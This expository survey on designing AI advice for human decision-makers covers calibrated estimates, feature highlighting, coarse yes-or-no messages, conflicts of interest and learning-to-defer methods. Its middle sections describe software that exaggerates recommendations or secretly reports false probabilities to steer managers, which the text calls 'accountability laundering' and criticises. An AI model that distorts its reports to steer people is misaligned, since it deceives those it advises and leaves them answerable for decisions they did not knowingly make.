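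People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but their relative accuracy varied widely between cases. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. The estimated curve was close to convex, so the researchers predicted that the best policy would let the machine decide the cases where it was confident and show people its exact estimate in the rest.

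In September 2024, they tried five policies on about 2,000 new participants. The predictions in the table come from the first stage.

| Who decides | What people see in their cases | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, people the rest | exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people the rest | only the average for these cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
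| People decide everything | exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | one of three averages: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was in the last row, where people had no help with individual statements. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easy for them. This violates the assumption about V, but only slightly. Data on unaided decisions would have led to much worse predictions: 61% accuracy after the lowest of the three averages and 74% after the highest, when people reached 73% and 78%.

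The best policy beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points, so people contributed something. But it beat the policy in the second row, which gave people no estimate for the individual case, by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the machine. The estimates added little because the machine was already deciding the cases in which its estimate was informative. When people decided every case, seeing the estimates raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points.

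Participants misused the estimates mainly because they were too sure of their own information. Twenty-nine percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. In a model of how they combined the two sources, correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier X-ray study, by contrast, gave the AI's prediction too little weight but were not overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, training people to trust the machine would help the radiologists more than the fact-checkers.

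To calculate the effect of a better model, the researchers kept the curve V and replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat the machine alone by 0.4 points instead of 2.3. People would be only slightly better than Sol on most of the statements left to them.

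If people decided every case with Sol's estimates, they would be right 83.0% of the time, over three percentage points less often than Sol alone. These figures involve no new participants and assume that people would treat a 90% estimate from Sol as they treated one from GPT-4o. People who know that a model is much better may defer to it more.

### Choosing a few facts to show

An estimate is compact, but a manager can't check it or see which of their own observations it already includes. A machine can instead point to a few facts in the file, such as the gap in employment that two managers read differently in the earlier example. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess call the manager who only notes the gap *naive* and the one who asks why the machine picked it *sophisticated*. Both infer the rest of the file from similar cases they have seen,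 but only the sophisticated manager takes into account the machine's rule for choosing facts.

Suppose two facts about an applicant matter. A certificate is worth 0 or 1 point, past experience is worth 0 or 11, and all four combinations are equally common. The machine may reveal only one fact. It reveals the certificate score if the two scores add up to an odd number, and the experience score otherwise. A sophisticated reader can use this rule to work out both facts from the one revealed. For example, if the machine reveals a certificate score of 1, the total must be odd, so the experience score is 0.

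The same rule works badly for naive readers. Half the time they see only the certificate score and guess 5.5 for experience, which is wrong by 5.5 points either way. Their average squared error is 15.25. If the machine always revealed experience, it would be 0.25. Always revealing experience is the best rule for naive readers, but it leaves sophisticated readers without the perfect knowledge they could have had. If both facts were worth 0 or 11, sophisticated readers would have an average squared error of 30.25 under this rule, when zero was possible. Guo and Spiess show that the loss from designing for the wrong kind of reader has no upper limit, whichever kind the design assumes.

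Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, even when every fact is a yes or a no and the machine may reveal only one. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The disclosure problem is hard because, to these readers, a message means whatever the cases behind it have in common. Moving one case to another message changes what both messages mean, so the designer has to sort all the cases into groups at once. For naive readers, the designer can take each case separately, try every small set of facts, and keep the set that leads the reader closest to the truth.

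Even a naive reader may be better off with fewer facts. For example, suppose two warning signs never occur together: a third of cases have the first, a third have the second, and a third have neither. If a case has neither and the machine reveals only that the first is absent, the reader's probability for the second rises from one third to one half, even though the second is also absent. The reader's total squared error over both signs is then slightly higher than it would have been with no message.

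Guo and Spiess also ran a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. A simulated naive reader knew how 44 characteristics of homes usually go together, and estimated a home's market value and its other characteristics from the facts revealed, which never included the market value. The researchers scaled the errors so that a reader given no facts had an error of 1.

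| Facts revealed | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.385 |
| One, chosen for each home | 0.392 |
| Ten, chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 |
| As many as helped, chosen for each home (typically 25) | 0.132 |

When the algorithm chose facts separately for each home, one fact did nearly as well as ten that were the same for every home. Ten facts chosen this way did better than all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that minor details can distort the reader's estimate of the value. But the algorithm, unlike most advisers, had each home's market value. It could not reveal that value, but it selected facts that moved the reader's estimate towards it, so its selection carried information that the 43 facts did not contain. A hiring algorithm has no data on how an applicant will turn out, so it couldn't choose facts in this way. The simulation supports choosing facts case by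 case, but it is weak evidence that hiding facts helps.

Drawing conclusions from which facts the machine chose did not help on the real homes either. With three chosen facts, a simulated sophisticated reader, who drew such conclusions, had an error of 0.264, against 0.249 for the naive reader. The sophisticated reader did better on artificial homes generated from its own model of the housing market. To benefit from interpreting the machine's choices, a reader thus needs an accurate picture of the cases as well as of the rule for choosing facts. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, which is sensible when a firm can't tell how its managers interpret those choices.

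### When a yes or no works better than a probability

The fact-checkers did about as well with three possible messages as with exact estimates. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that a less precise message can be clearly better. They asked 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real loan applications whose outcomes were known. An AI model trained on 300,000 applications estimated the probability that each applicant would repay on time. The specialists decided ten cases with no AI, ten with the exact probability, and ten with each of three yes-or-no messages, which stated whether the probability was above 30%, above 50% or above 70%.

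| Message from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Only the 50% threshold helped clearly. Specialists did four points better with it than with the exact probability, and decided about 7% faster. Because they earned the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct denial, someone who had only the AI's estimate should switch from denying to approving at 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted from their theory that this threshold would be close to the best.

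Withholding the exact probability can improve a decision when the reader gives the AI too little weight. Suppose the AI gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of repaying, and the specialist has a slightly unfavourable impression. A specialist who underweights the AI's advice denies the loan after seeing the 60% figure. If the message says only that the probability is above 50%, the specialist can't distinguish this applicant from others at 80% or 95%. The message is therefore stronger evidence than "60%", and the specialist approves the loan, which is closer to what a rational reader would do with the exact figure. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the specialist's own impression of a case, some yes-or-no message would always work better than the exact probability for a reader who misjudges evidence. Without that knowledge, the threshold has to suit many readers, and the gain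 is no longer certain.

The specialists in this experiment had no useful private information. The AI had used every detail they saw, and their own impressions did not improve on its prediction. On average, departing from that prediction was a mistake, so a message that increased compliance was bound to help if its threshold was right. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. The yes-or-no message is therefore a remedy for cases in which the law or the lender requires a person to decide.

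The fact-checkers could look things up, so some of their disagreement with the AI was worth keeping. The two theories also start from different assumptions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky assume that a message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it implies. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this fails when the person's information overlaps with the machine's, as it did with the loans. They assume instead that stronger evidence never makes a person less likely to approve, and allow people to misjudge it in almost any other way.

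The difference in wording may matter as much. The fact-checkers' three messages were still probabilities, because the researchers wanted to avoid effects of phrasing. The loan specialists read "Yes" or "No", which looks much like a recommendation. Neither experiment compared a yes-or-no message with an average probability that conveyed the same information, so we can't tell how much of the four-point gain came from blurring and how much from wording. When offered a choice at the end, 69 specialists wanted the exact probability, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI.

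### Evidence the reader already has

The value of an estimate depends on what other information a person has, and an estimate that is nearly useless alone can be very valuable when combined with another. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has examined a patient and raises a flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both examine the patient and raise a flag, and they make their mistakes independently, the probability is 83.1%.

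An AI that reads the same X-ray as a doctor and detects the same things may score well on tests and still add almost nothing. A designer choosing between two models should therefore compare how much each adds to the doctor's information, because the advantage of the model that scores higher alone may come from evidence the doctor already has.

Overlap between the machine's information and the reader's wastes time and can also increase the reader's error, because people tend to treat the machine's opinion as independent of their own. Economists call this *correlation neglect*, and the radiologists who counted the same image twice are an example. Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice on a person's average error into two parts: the reduction that a perfect reader would gain from the new information, and the increase caused by misreading it. Advice does harm when the increase is larger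 than the reduction.

In the model, the person and the machine each form an opinion by averaging equally reliable clues. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. In an invented example, the person has 12 clues and the overlap is three quarters. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice. The table shows the average squared error, scaled so that a single clue would have an error of 100. It leaves out anything the person knew before seeing the clues.

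| Machine's clues | Shared with the person | Person alone | Machine alone | Both, overlap ignored | Both, overlap taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 12 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

The weakest machine has one clue the person lacks, but its advice still makes the person's estimate worse, because counting the three shared clues twice does more harm than the new clue does good. The person and the second machine do better together than either does alone. The strongest machine does slightly better alone than with the person.

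Amin and colleagues find this sequence when overlap is intermediate. When overlap is low, even a weak machine helps. When it is very high, advice is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the machine is good enough to take over. In all three cases, the machine alone eventually does best if people don't learn to use it better.

In the model, the overlap also stays about the same as machines improve, if they keep using the same kinds of data. A new source, such as a camera in the consulting room, could change it. These results assume an idealised reader, and no experiment has yet tested the thresholds, but the results help explain why the fact-checkers gained from exact estimates. The correlation between the AI's estimates and people's unaided judgments was low, between 0.13 and 0.20 when the researchers analysed true and false statements separately.

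### Advice that replaces the reader's own inquiry

So far we have assumed that the reader's own information is fixed, but a doctor who receives a reassuring risk score may order fewer tests. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. Their own information became slightly less accurate as a result, mainly for statements that the AI rated as probably false. Other workers may react more strongly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%, and people were more accurate overall with a less precise AI.

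*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that advice can have this effect even on a perfectly rational person, so laziness need not be the cause. In the model, the person reads the advice, decides how much more evidence to gather, and then acts. The person weighs the result against the effort of gathering evidence. The researchers judge the advice by the result alone, as a hospital might if it sees how patients fare but not how hard the doctor worked.

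In their main example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. The benefit of treatment depends on the patient's condition.

| Condition | Share of patients | Benefit of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run some tests before deciding. The average benefit is 0.364 per patient, and the doctor's effort in testing is equivalent to 0.244. An AI then identifies every severe case. The doctor treats those patients, which yields an average benefit of 0.3 across all patients. Of the remaining patients, a third have the mild condition and two thirds would be harmed by treatment. Testing them is no longer worth the doctor's effort, so the doctor treats none of them, including the mild cases who would have benefited. The average benefit falls by 17.6%, although the AI made no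 mistakes and the doctor is better off after counting the effort saved.

More informative advice can make decisions worse if it discourages doctors from ordering tests. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some signal does harm in this way, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which decisions first get worse and then better. The advice has to become good enough to replace the tests it discourages. Making advice easier to understand can do harm for the same reason. To catch this, a hospital should track how many tests doctors order after reading the advice, as well as how accurate the advice is.

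This kind of harm needs at least three possible conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two, such as true or false, advice can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average, for any set of actions and a broad family of costs. The advice can change how much the person investigates, but it can't divert them from one question to another. In the treatment example, by contrast, the AI told the doctor who was severely ill, and the doctor stopped checking which of the others had the mild condition.

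The fact-checking experiment had only two possible answers, so this theory would predict its small loss from reduced effort. The experiment is a poor guide to a clinic, where a doctor has to choose among several diagnoses and may stop looking for the others after an alert about one.

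## What if the human and the machine want different things?

The shared goal in these models is a strong assumption, because a decision rarely affects everyone involved in the same way. A manager who makes a bad hire has to explain it, and one who reads every file carefully has less time for other work. Neither burden falls directly on the firm. The software may also come from another company, which has its own reasons for wanting people to follow the software's advice.

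When their interests differ, a designer who expects a manager to resist the algorithm's advice may exaggerate it, and a manager who expects exaggeration may discount it. Even if they understand each other perfectly, their decisions can be worse than if they had cooperated.

### Hotel managers and the effort of changing a price

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, found such a conflict between parties who seem to want the same thing. They studied nine hotels, mostly at resorts, that bought price recommendations from an outside company. Their data cover about 14 months and include almost 6 million daily price observations and about 60,000 bookings. The company charged a fixed fee but advertised its clients' revenue gains, so it wanted the hotels to do well. But its software could revise a recommendation with no effort, while a manager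 had to spend time changing a price.

For a given room and arrival date, the recommendation changed about once a week and the price about once every five weeks. When managers in the researchers' main sample changed a price, they set it to exactly the recommended price 84% of the time. When they chose a different price, it moved by only about 0.73% for every 1% change in the recommendation.

The researchers explain this with a model in which the best price has changed by x + y + z per cent since the manager last set it. The software has access to x. The manager sees the recommendation and can simply leave the old price in place. A manager who makes the effort to attend to it learns y and can then copy the recommendation with one click. A manager who makes the further effort to think it through also learns z and can set any price.

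Suppose the best price has moved by 10%. A manager who believes it has moved by 12% is more likely to change the price, so the company gains by exaggerating. It stops exaggerating further when the harm from managers copying exaggerated prices outweighs the benefit of more frequent changes. The managers in the model expect the exaggeration and discount it, so the company can't return to honest advice on its own. Managers would read an honest 10% as about 8%.

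Garcia and colleagues chose the model's parameters so that simulated managers matched the real ones on seven measures, such as how often they changed and copied prices. They also required that the company could not gain by exaggerating slightly more or less. They estimated that recommendations exaggerate price changes by a factor of 1.2. They then calculated how much different arrangements would reduce the loss from wrong prices, compared with never changing prices.

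| Who sets prices | Reduction in loss across the nine hotels |
|---|---|
| Managers with recommendations, counting their effort | 0.2–1.6% |
| Managers with recommendations, ignoring their effort | 1–3% |
| Software, still exaggerating | 4–33% |
| Software, without exaggeration | 4–36% |

About 80% of the gain from full automation comes from changing prices more often, and only 10% from ending the exaggeration. The gain is limited because the software has data only on x, which accounts for 4–36% of the variation in the best price, depending on the hotel. Managers could find out the rest but seldom think it worth their time. If they could do so with little effort, automation would be worse than advice.

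These figures come from simulations, and none of the hotels tried full automation. The researchers also had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from the managers' behaviour. In laboratory experiments people give even honest advice too little weight, so the managers may have been discounting honest recommendations. If so, that part of the failure would be a coordination problem, which the company could reduce by showing managers how accurate its past recommendations had been.

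The more important problem is that managers rarely change prices. This is a failure of cooperation, since the manager alone makes the effort. Exaggerating recommendations is a poor remedy because it makes the copied prices wrong and presses managers to spend time they would rather spend on something else. Making prices easier to change would serve both sides. Some companies in the industry already apply changes automatically within an agreed price range and ask for approval only outside it.

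### The fear of overruling the machine

A judge may share the court's goals and understand the advice, but still follow it too closely because overruling it is risky. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra loss when they go against the machine's recommendation and are wrong. The loss may come from an audit, a malpractice suit or bad publicity. It may also be psychological, if the person treats the recommended action as the default and feels losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

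Let c be the harm of detaining a defendant who would have behaved well, and d the harm of releasing one who offends. The judge should release a defendant whose probability of offending is at most c/(c + d). If the machine has recommended detention, releasing someone who then offends costs the judge an additional Δ, and the threshold falls to

c / (c + d + Δ).

If all three numbers equal 1, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after considering everything, including the recommendation, will then detain a defendant the court would want released.

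When the human and the machine want different things, advice can be worse than no advice. Suppose the machine estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 55% risk of offending and recommends detaining them all. At the hearing, the judge can tell that half of them have a 40% risk and the other half 70%. A judge who doesn't fear blame releases the first half and detains the second. On average, 20 of those released offend and 15 of those detained would have behaved well, for a total of 35 mistakes. A judge who fears blame has a lower threshold for detention and detains all 100, which leads to 45 mistakes on average, because 45 of them would have behaved well.

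If the machine gives no recommendation for these defendants, the judge has none to defy and makes 35 mistakes again. Little is lost, because a score of 55% contains little information. At 95% the recommendation is more useful, and the judge will seldom have good reason to overrule it. The machine should therefore withhold its recommendation when the score is in the middle of the range. If it has to recommend something in every case, it should usually be more sparing with the recommendation that people are afraid to overrule. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when the machine can withhold recommendations, some rule always leads to decisions at least as good as those the person or the machine would make alone, provided that people aren't blamed because a recommendation was withheld.

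The model has not been tested on real judges, and it assumes that a judge without advice has the right priorities. Real judges may already be too cautious, because a release that goes wrong is visible, unlike a needless detention. A recommendation to release could then improve decisions by protecting judges from blame, which is how Albright interprets the behaviour of the bail judges described earlier.

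Excessive compliance of this kind is a failure of cooperation, and the direct remedy is to change what the judge fears, for example by auditing detentions as well as releases. Withholding advice steers the judge only mildly, because the court can announce in advance when it will do so and the judge has more discretion.

### Who should have the final say?

The person's effort can also depend on who has authority. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm choosing a project. An AI identifies the best one with probability E. An employee can also investigate, and succeeds with a probability that rises with effort. The firm benefits from the effort, but the employee bears the burden of it.

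Suppose first that they agree on which project is best, and that the employee working alone would find it 80% of the time. The firm adds an AI that finds it half the time, so the employee's effort now matters only in the other half of cases. In a simple version of the model, the employee responds by halving the effort and succeeds in 40% of those cases. Together, the employee and the AI find the best project 70% of the time (50% plus 40% of the remaining 50%), so the firm was better off without the AI. With these numbers, an AI helps only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

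Authority matters when the two prefer different projects. Suppose the AI still succeeds half the time, and the employee values the firm's favourite project half as much as their own favourite. An employee with the final say works harder, because success then guarantees the project they want. They succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% if the AI has the final say. The table shows the firm's average result as a share of the best possible.

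| Value to the firm of the employee's favourite | Employee decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the best project | 74% | 68% |
| 60% of the best project | 56% | 62% |

The firm should therefore give authority to an employee whose preferences are close to its own, even though the AI would choose better whenever it had an answer. Athey and colleagues show that the firm may also gain from an AI that is less reliable than it could be. It may even gain from what they call an antagonistic AI, whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work harder to avoid them.

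Cooperation fails in these cases even when both sides want the same project, because they don't share the effort of finding it. An antagonistic AI might improve the firm's decisions, but it does so by making the employee's alternative worse. Paying employees for their effort would be fairer, but the model doesn't include that option. Employees in the model are also assumed to adjust their effort precisely to its value, whereas the fact-checkers who spent less time on statements when the AI seemed sure lost only a little accuracy.

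### When a human in the loop lowers quality

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) asks when an organisation should hand a case to a person who knows more than the machine but has other priorities. Suppose a child-protection agency wants to investigate any family with a risk of at least 30%. Every investigation means more work for the social worker, who therefore investigates only when the risk is at least 50%. The agency and the social worker disagree about families with a risk between 30% and 50%.

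Now suppose the software gives a family a risk of 55%. If the worker knows nothing more, they investigate, as the agency wants. A worker with strong private information might revise the risk to either 15% or 95%. The agency would agree with the worker's decision either way, so it should hand over the case. A worker with weaker information might revise the risk to 45% or 65%, and would drop the case at 45%. Here the agency does better by acting on the score alone, so a slightly informed worker can be worse for it than an uninformed one. Xu proves that handing over a case helps only if the worker's possible estimates lie on opposite sides of the whole range of risks where the worker and the agency disagree.

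A law that requires a person to decide every case can therefore lower the quality of decisions. Xu's example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Xu reads the article strictly, since a person can oversee a system without deciding every case.

More accurate scores can also do harm if the worker has to decide. Suppose half the families have a risk of 42% and half have a risk of 62%, and the worker can't tell them apart without scores. Given exact scores, the worker doesn't investigate the families at 42%. Without scores, every family seems to have a risk of 52%, so the worker investigates them all, as the agency wants. Xu shows that the most accurate algorithm may not be the best even when the agency is free to decide cases itself.

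Xu proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. "Quality" here also means success by the agency's standards. If a 30% threshold leads to investigations in too many homes, the worker's reluctance improves decisions. The problem is again a failure to cooperate, and hiding scores settles the disagreement in the agency's favour without anyone having to justify its threshold.

### Steering people through recommendations

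If a machine can predict how a person will respond to its recommendations, it can choose the one that leads to the decision that best meets its objective. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager who underestimates high probabilities. When the software reports an 80% chance of repayment, the manager acts as if it were 67%. When it reports 94%, the manager acts as if it were 80%. The software can learn this pattern from past decisions, even those made when it reported its true estimates.

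The manager in this example wants accurate decisions but misreads the number, which is a coordination failure. The problem is different if the manager deliberately favours some applicants. Suppose the manager doubles the odds of repayment for a certain group, so that an accurate 50% becomes 67%. The software can report 33%, which the manager turns back into 50%. But a manager who notices can work out the true figure and double the odds again. The software then has to report 20%, and after another round 11%. Eventually it reports a number near zero for almost everyone, and its recommendations contain hardly any information.

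If both sides account for all this, the software can credibly give only a range, such as "between 40% and 70%". Xu and Dean adapt this result from a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Advice tends to become vaguer as interests diverge, and when the disagreement is extreme, the software sends the same message in every case.

The case for steering is strongest in this model because the machine already knows the ideal decision and the person has no private information. In most workplaces the person has some private information, and steering would suppress it along with the bias. If the steering is secret, the manager is also held responsible for a decision that the software's designer in effect made, a problem Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering".

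A reasonable test is whether the designer could tell people about the method. A bank could explain to its managers that they tend to underrate high probabilities, and offer a corrected scale to those who want one. If it reported false probabilities to cancel out their preferences, it couldn't expect the method to keep working once they knew. This reliance on secrecy is objectionable even if it improves accuracy. A bank that finds its managers discriminating can instead forbid it, review their decisions or take the decisions away from them, and be openly accountable for what it did.

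A machine can sometimes advise a person better when its preferences differ from hers. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, describe a driver who prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but mistakes route 2 for the best one 10% of the time. If an app shares her preferences and shows her the top two routes, she still chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If the app wrongly ranks route 3 above route 2, it shows her routes 1 and 3, and she always picks route 1. The gain arises because the app's mistake differs from hers and it still ranks route 1 first.

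### When the client also asks another AI

An adviser may also have to compete with the client's personal AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an adviser who can predict what the assistant will say, but not whether the client will consult it.

Suppose the client and the adviser both think the right figure is 100, and the assistant will say 70. A client who doesn't ask the assistant averages their own figure with the adviser's, so the adviser should say 100. A client who does ask averages all three, so the adviser should say 130. If there is a 50% chance that the client will ask, the adviser's best compromise is to say about 109. The client then ends up at about 105 without the assistant and 93 with it. The adviser's expected loss is zero if clients never ask or always ask. With these weights, the loss is greatest when 60% of clients ask.

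In one experiment from the same study, 69 participants forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications for a grant. In some rounds, the main adviser's error was equal and opposite to the personal assistant's, so averaging the two would have given the exact answer. Participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 when the main adviser did not compensate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In earlier rounds with both advisers, participants had kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast, which helps explain why the errors didn't cancel. The researchers constructed the compensating advice using the true answers, which a real adviser doesn't have.

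If the adviser wants the client to reach the truth, this is a coordination problem. Asking whether the client has consulted an assistant, and discussing the assistant's answer, is a simpler solution than naming a false figure. The experiment suggests that asking each client would be more useful than relying on an average, because use of the assistant varied. When participants had to type a code to see its advice, 20 of the 69 never obtained it in ten rounds, while three obtained it every time. An adviser who wants to move the client towards its own target has a cooperation problem instead, and a client who suspects this has good reason to seek a second opinion.

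## When should the machine leave the decision to the human?

Nearly all the benefit in the fact-checking experiment came from dividing the statements between people and the machine. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that uses data to decide which cases to leave to the human, usually without giving any advice on them.

A deferral system has two parts. The *classifier* h takes the features X of a case and gives an answer, h(X). The *rejector* r takes the same features and returns 0 if the classifier's answer stands, or 1 if the case goes to the human, whom this literature calls the expert. If Y is the correct answer and M is the expert's answer, the loss to minimise is the average over all cases of

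(1 − r(X)) × [1 if h(X) ≠ Y] + r(X) × [1 if M ≠ Y].

Only one of the two terms applies in any case, so the loss is the share of cases that the team gets wrong.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, derives the best possible pair. The classifier should give the most probable answer. The rejector should defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least the model's highest class probability:

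P(M = Y | X) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X).

Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain kind of file turn out to be good, so software that hires them all is right 70% of the time. The software should defer if the manager decides correctly on 80% of such applicants, but it should make the decision itself if the manager is right on only 65%, even though it will be wrong about three in ten. The manager's private information affects the rule only through this accuracy, so the designer doesn't need to know what the manager learns in an interview. If the manager's time is costly, the designer subtracts that cost from the manager's side of the comparison.

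### Why being unsure is not enough

An older practice is to withhold every answer below a fixed level of confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the first version of the work that named learning to defer, shows that this practice is a special case of learning to defer in which the expert is equally reliable on every case.

When the expert's reliability varies, a fixed threshold can make a model defer too often or too rarely. In an example from Madras and colleagues, the model may defer to a doctor on melanomas without pigment, which the doctor detects even less well than the model, but not on illnesses that the doctor knows better. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on patients from that group.

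Deferral can also make a team less fair than either of its members. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets to be classified as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was only 3 points for a simulated expert. But it grew to 45 points when the researchers used separately trained models to assign each tweet to whichever of the two was more likely to be right. Their own method did not do significantly better. Testing the classifier and the expert separately would not have revealed this larger gap.

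### Training the model for its share of the cases

The best classifier in theory is the same with an expert as without one. A firm can therefore train the classifier first and add the rejector later, provided the model has enough flexibility and data to be as good as possible on every kind of case. A more limited model has to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others, so it should be trained to do well on the cases it will decide.

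Suppose type A makes up 60% of cases and type B the other 40%.

| | Right on type A | Right on type B | Right overall, alone | Right overall, with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 60% | 78% | – |
| General model | 85% | 85% | 85% | 88% |
| Specialised model | 70% | 95% | 80% | 92% |

In both teams, the human decides type A and the model decides type B. The specialised model's weakness on type A doesn't lower the team's accuracy, because the model never decides those cases. If a firm chose the general model for its better overall test score, its team would be four points less accurate. But specialisation makes the firm depend on the human. If the human is away and the model has to decide everything, the specialised model is five points less accurate than the general one.

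### Deferral as an extra class

The loss describes the right goal, but a computer can't minimise it directly. Training normally adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This loss counts mistakes, so it changes only when a decision flips. Most small steps flip none, which leaves training with no slope to follow. Searching through all possible models would take far too long.

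Researchers instead minimise a *surrogate*, a smooth function that is easier to work with. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it perfectly also leads to the best decisions under the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating deferral as an extra class. If there are K possible answers, the model computes K + 1 scores and turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. Let q(y) be the share for answer y and q(defer) the share for deferral. The surrogate for one training case is

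−log q(Y) − [1 if M = Y] × log q(defer).

The first term falls as the share of the correct answer rises. The second falls as the share of deferral rises, but it applies only if the expert got the case right. At the minimum, the shares are

q(y) = P(Y = y | X) / [1 + P(M = Y | X)]

q(defer) = P(M = Y | X) / [1 + P(M = Y | X)].

The denominators are the same, so choosing the option with the largest share gives the optimal rule. For the applicants who are good 70% of the time and a manager who is right 80% of the time, the shares are 39% for "hire", 17% for "don't hire" and 44% for "defer".

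Consistency guarantees little when the model is limited. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, with an expert who was good at one of them, and restricted the classifier and rejector to straight boundaries. The surrogate above did no better than training a classifier separately and comparing its confidence with the expert's. A version that ignored the correct answer wherever the expert was right did 6.4 percentage points better. This change made the classifier specialise, as in the example with types A and B.

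In a test with small photographs, the researchers used real people's answers to simulate an average human, who was right 95.2% of the time. The classifier and the simulated human together were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% when the researchers trained the system's parts separately. The classifier labeled about half the photographs itself and was right on 99.2% of those.

### Human effort as a budget

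*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats the same decision as a problem of allocating staff. When a machine takes over some cases, the people who used to decide them have time for the others. If it takes half the cases, twice as many doctors can review each remaining one. Raghu and colleagues therefore subtract the machine's error rate on each case from the human error rate at the level of effort that would be available, and automate the cases where the difference is largest. They call this procedure *triage*.

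One study tested ways of dividing photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes, between doctors and an algorithm. Doctors made errors in about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in about 4%. The best division reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from sending the algorithm's hard cases to doctors, and part from having more doctors look at each of them. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs. A hospital that could identify those photographs in advance could automate them even if it considered a machine's error many times worse than a doctor's.

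### Several experts, and what to show them

The optimal rule extends easily to several experts, such as the doctors in a hospital. The system estimates how likely each expert is to be right, and defers to the best one if that expert is more likely to be right than the model.

The extra-class surrogate does not extend as well to several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that it adds a term for every expert who got a case right. A case that ten experts got right therefore has eleven times the weight in training of one that they all got wrong, and adding redundant experts can make the classifier worse. An earlier remedy rewards only the correct expert with the highest score. But it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so the system may never learn to use a specialist in some rare condition.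 Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's accuracy as a separate yes-or-no question, alongside an ordinary classifier. On a standard set of clothing images, this did better than the extra-class surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

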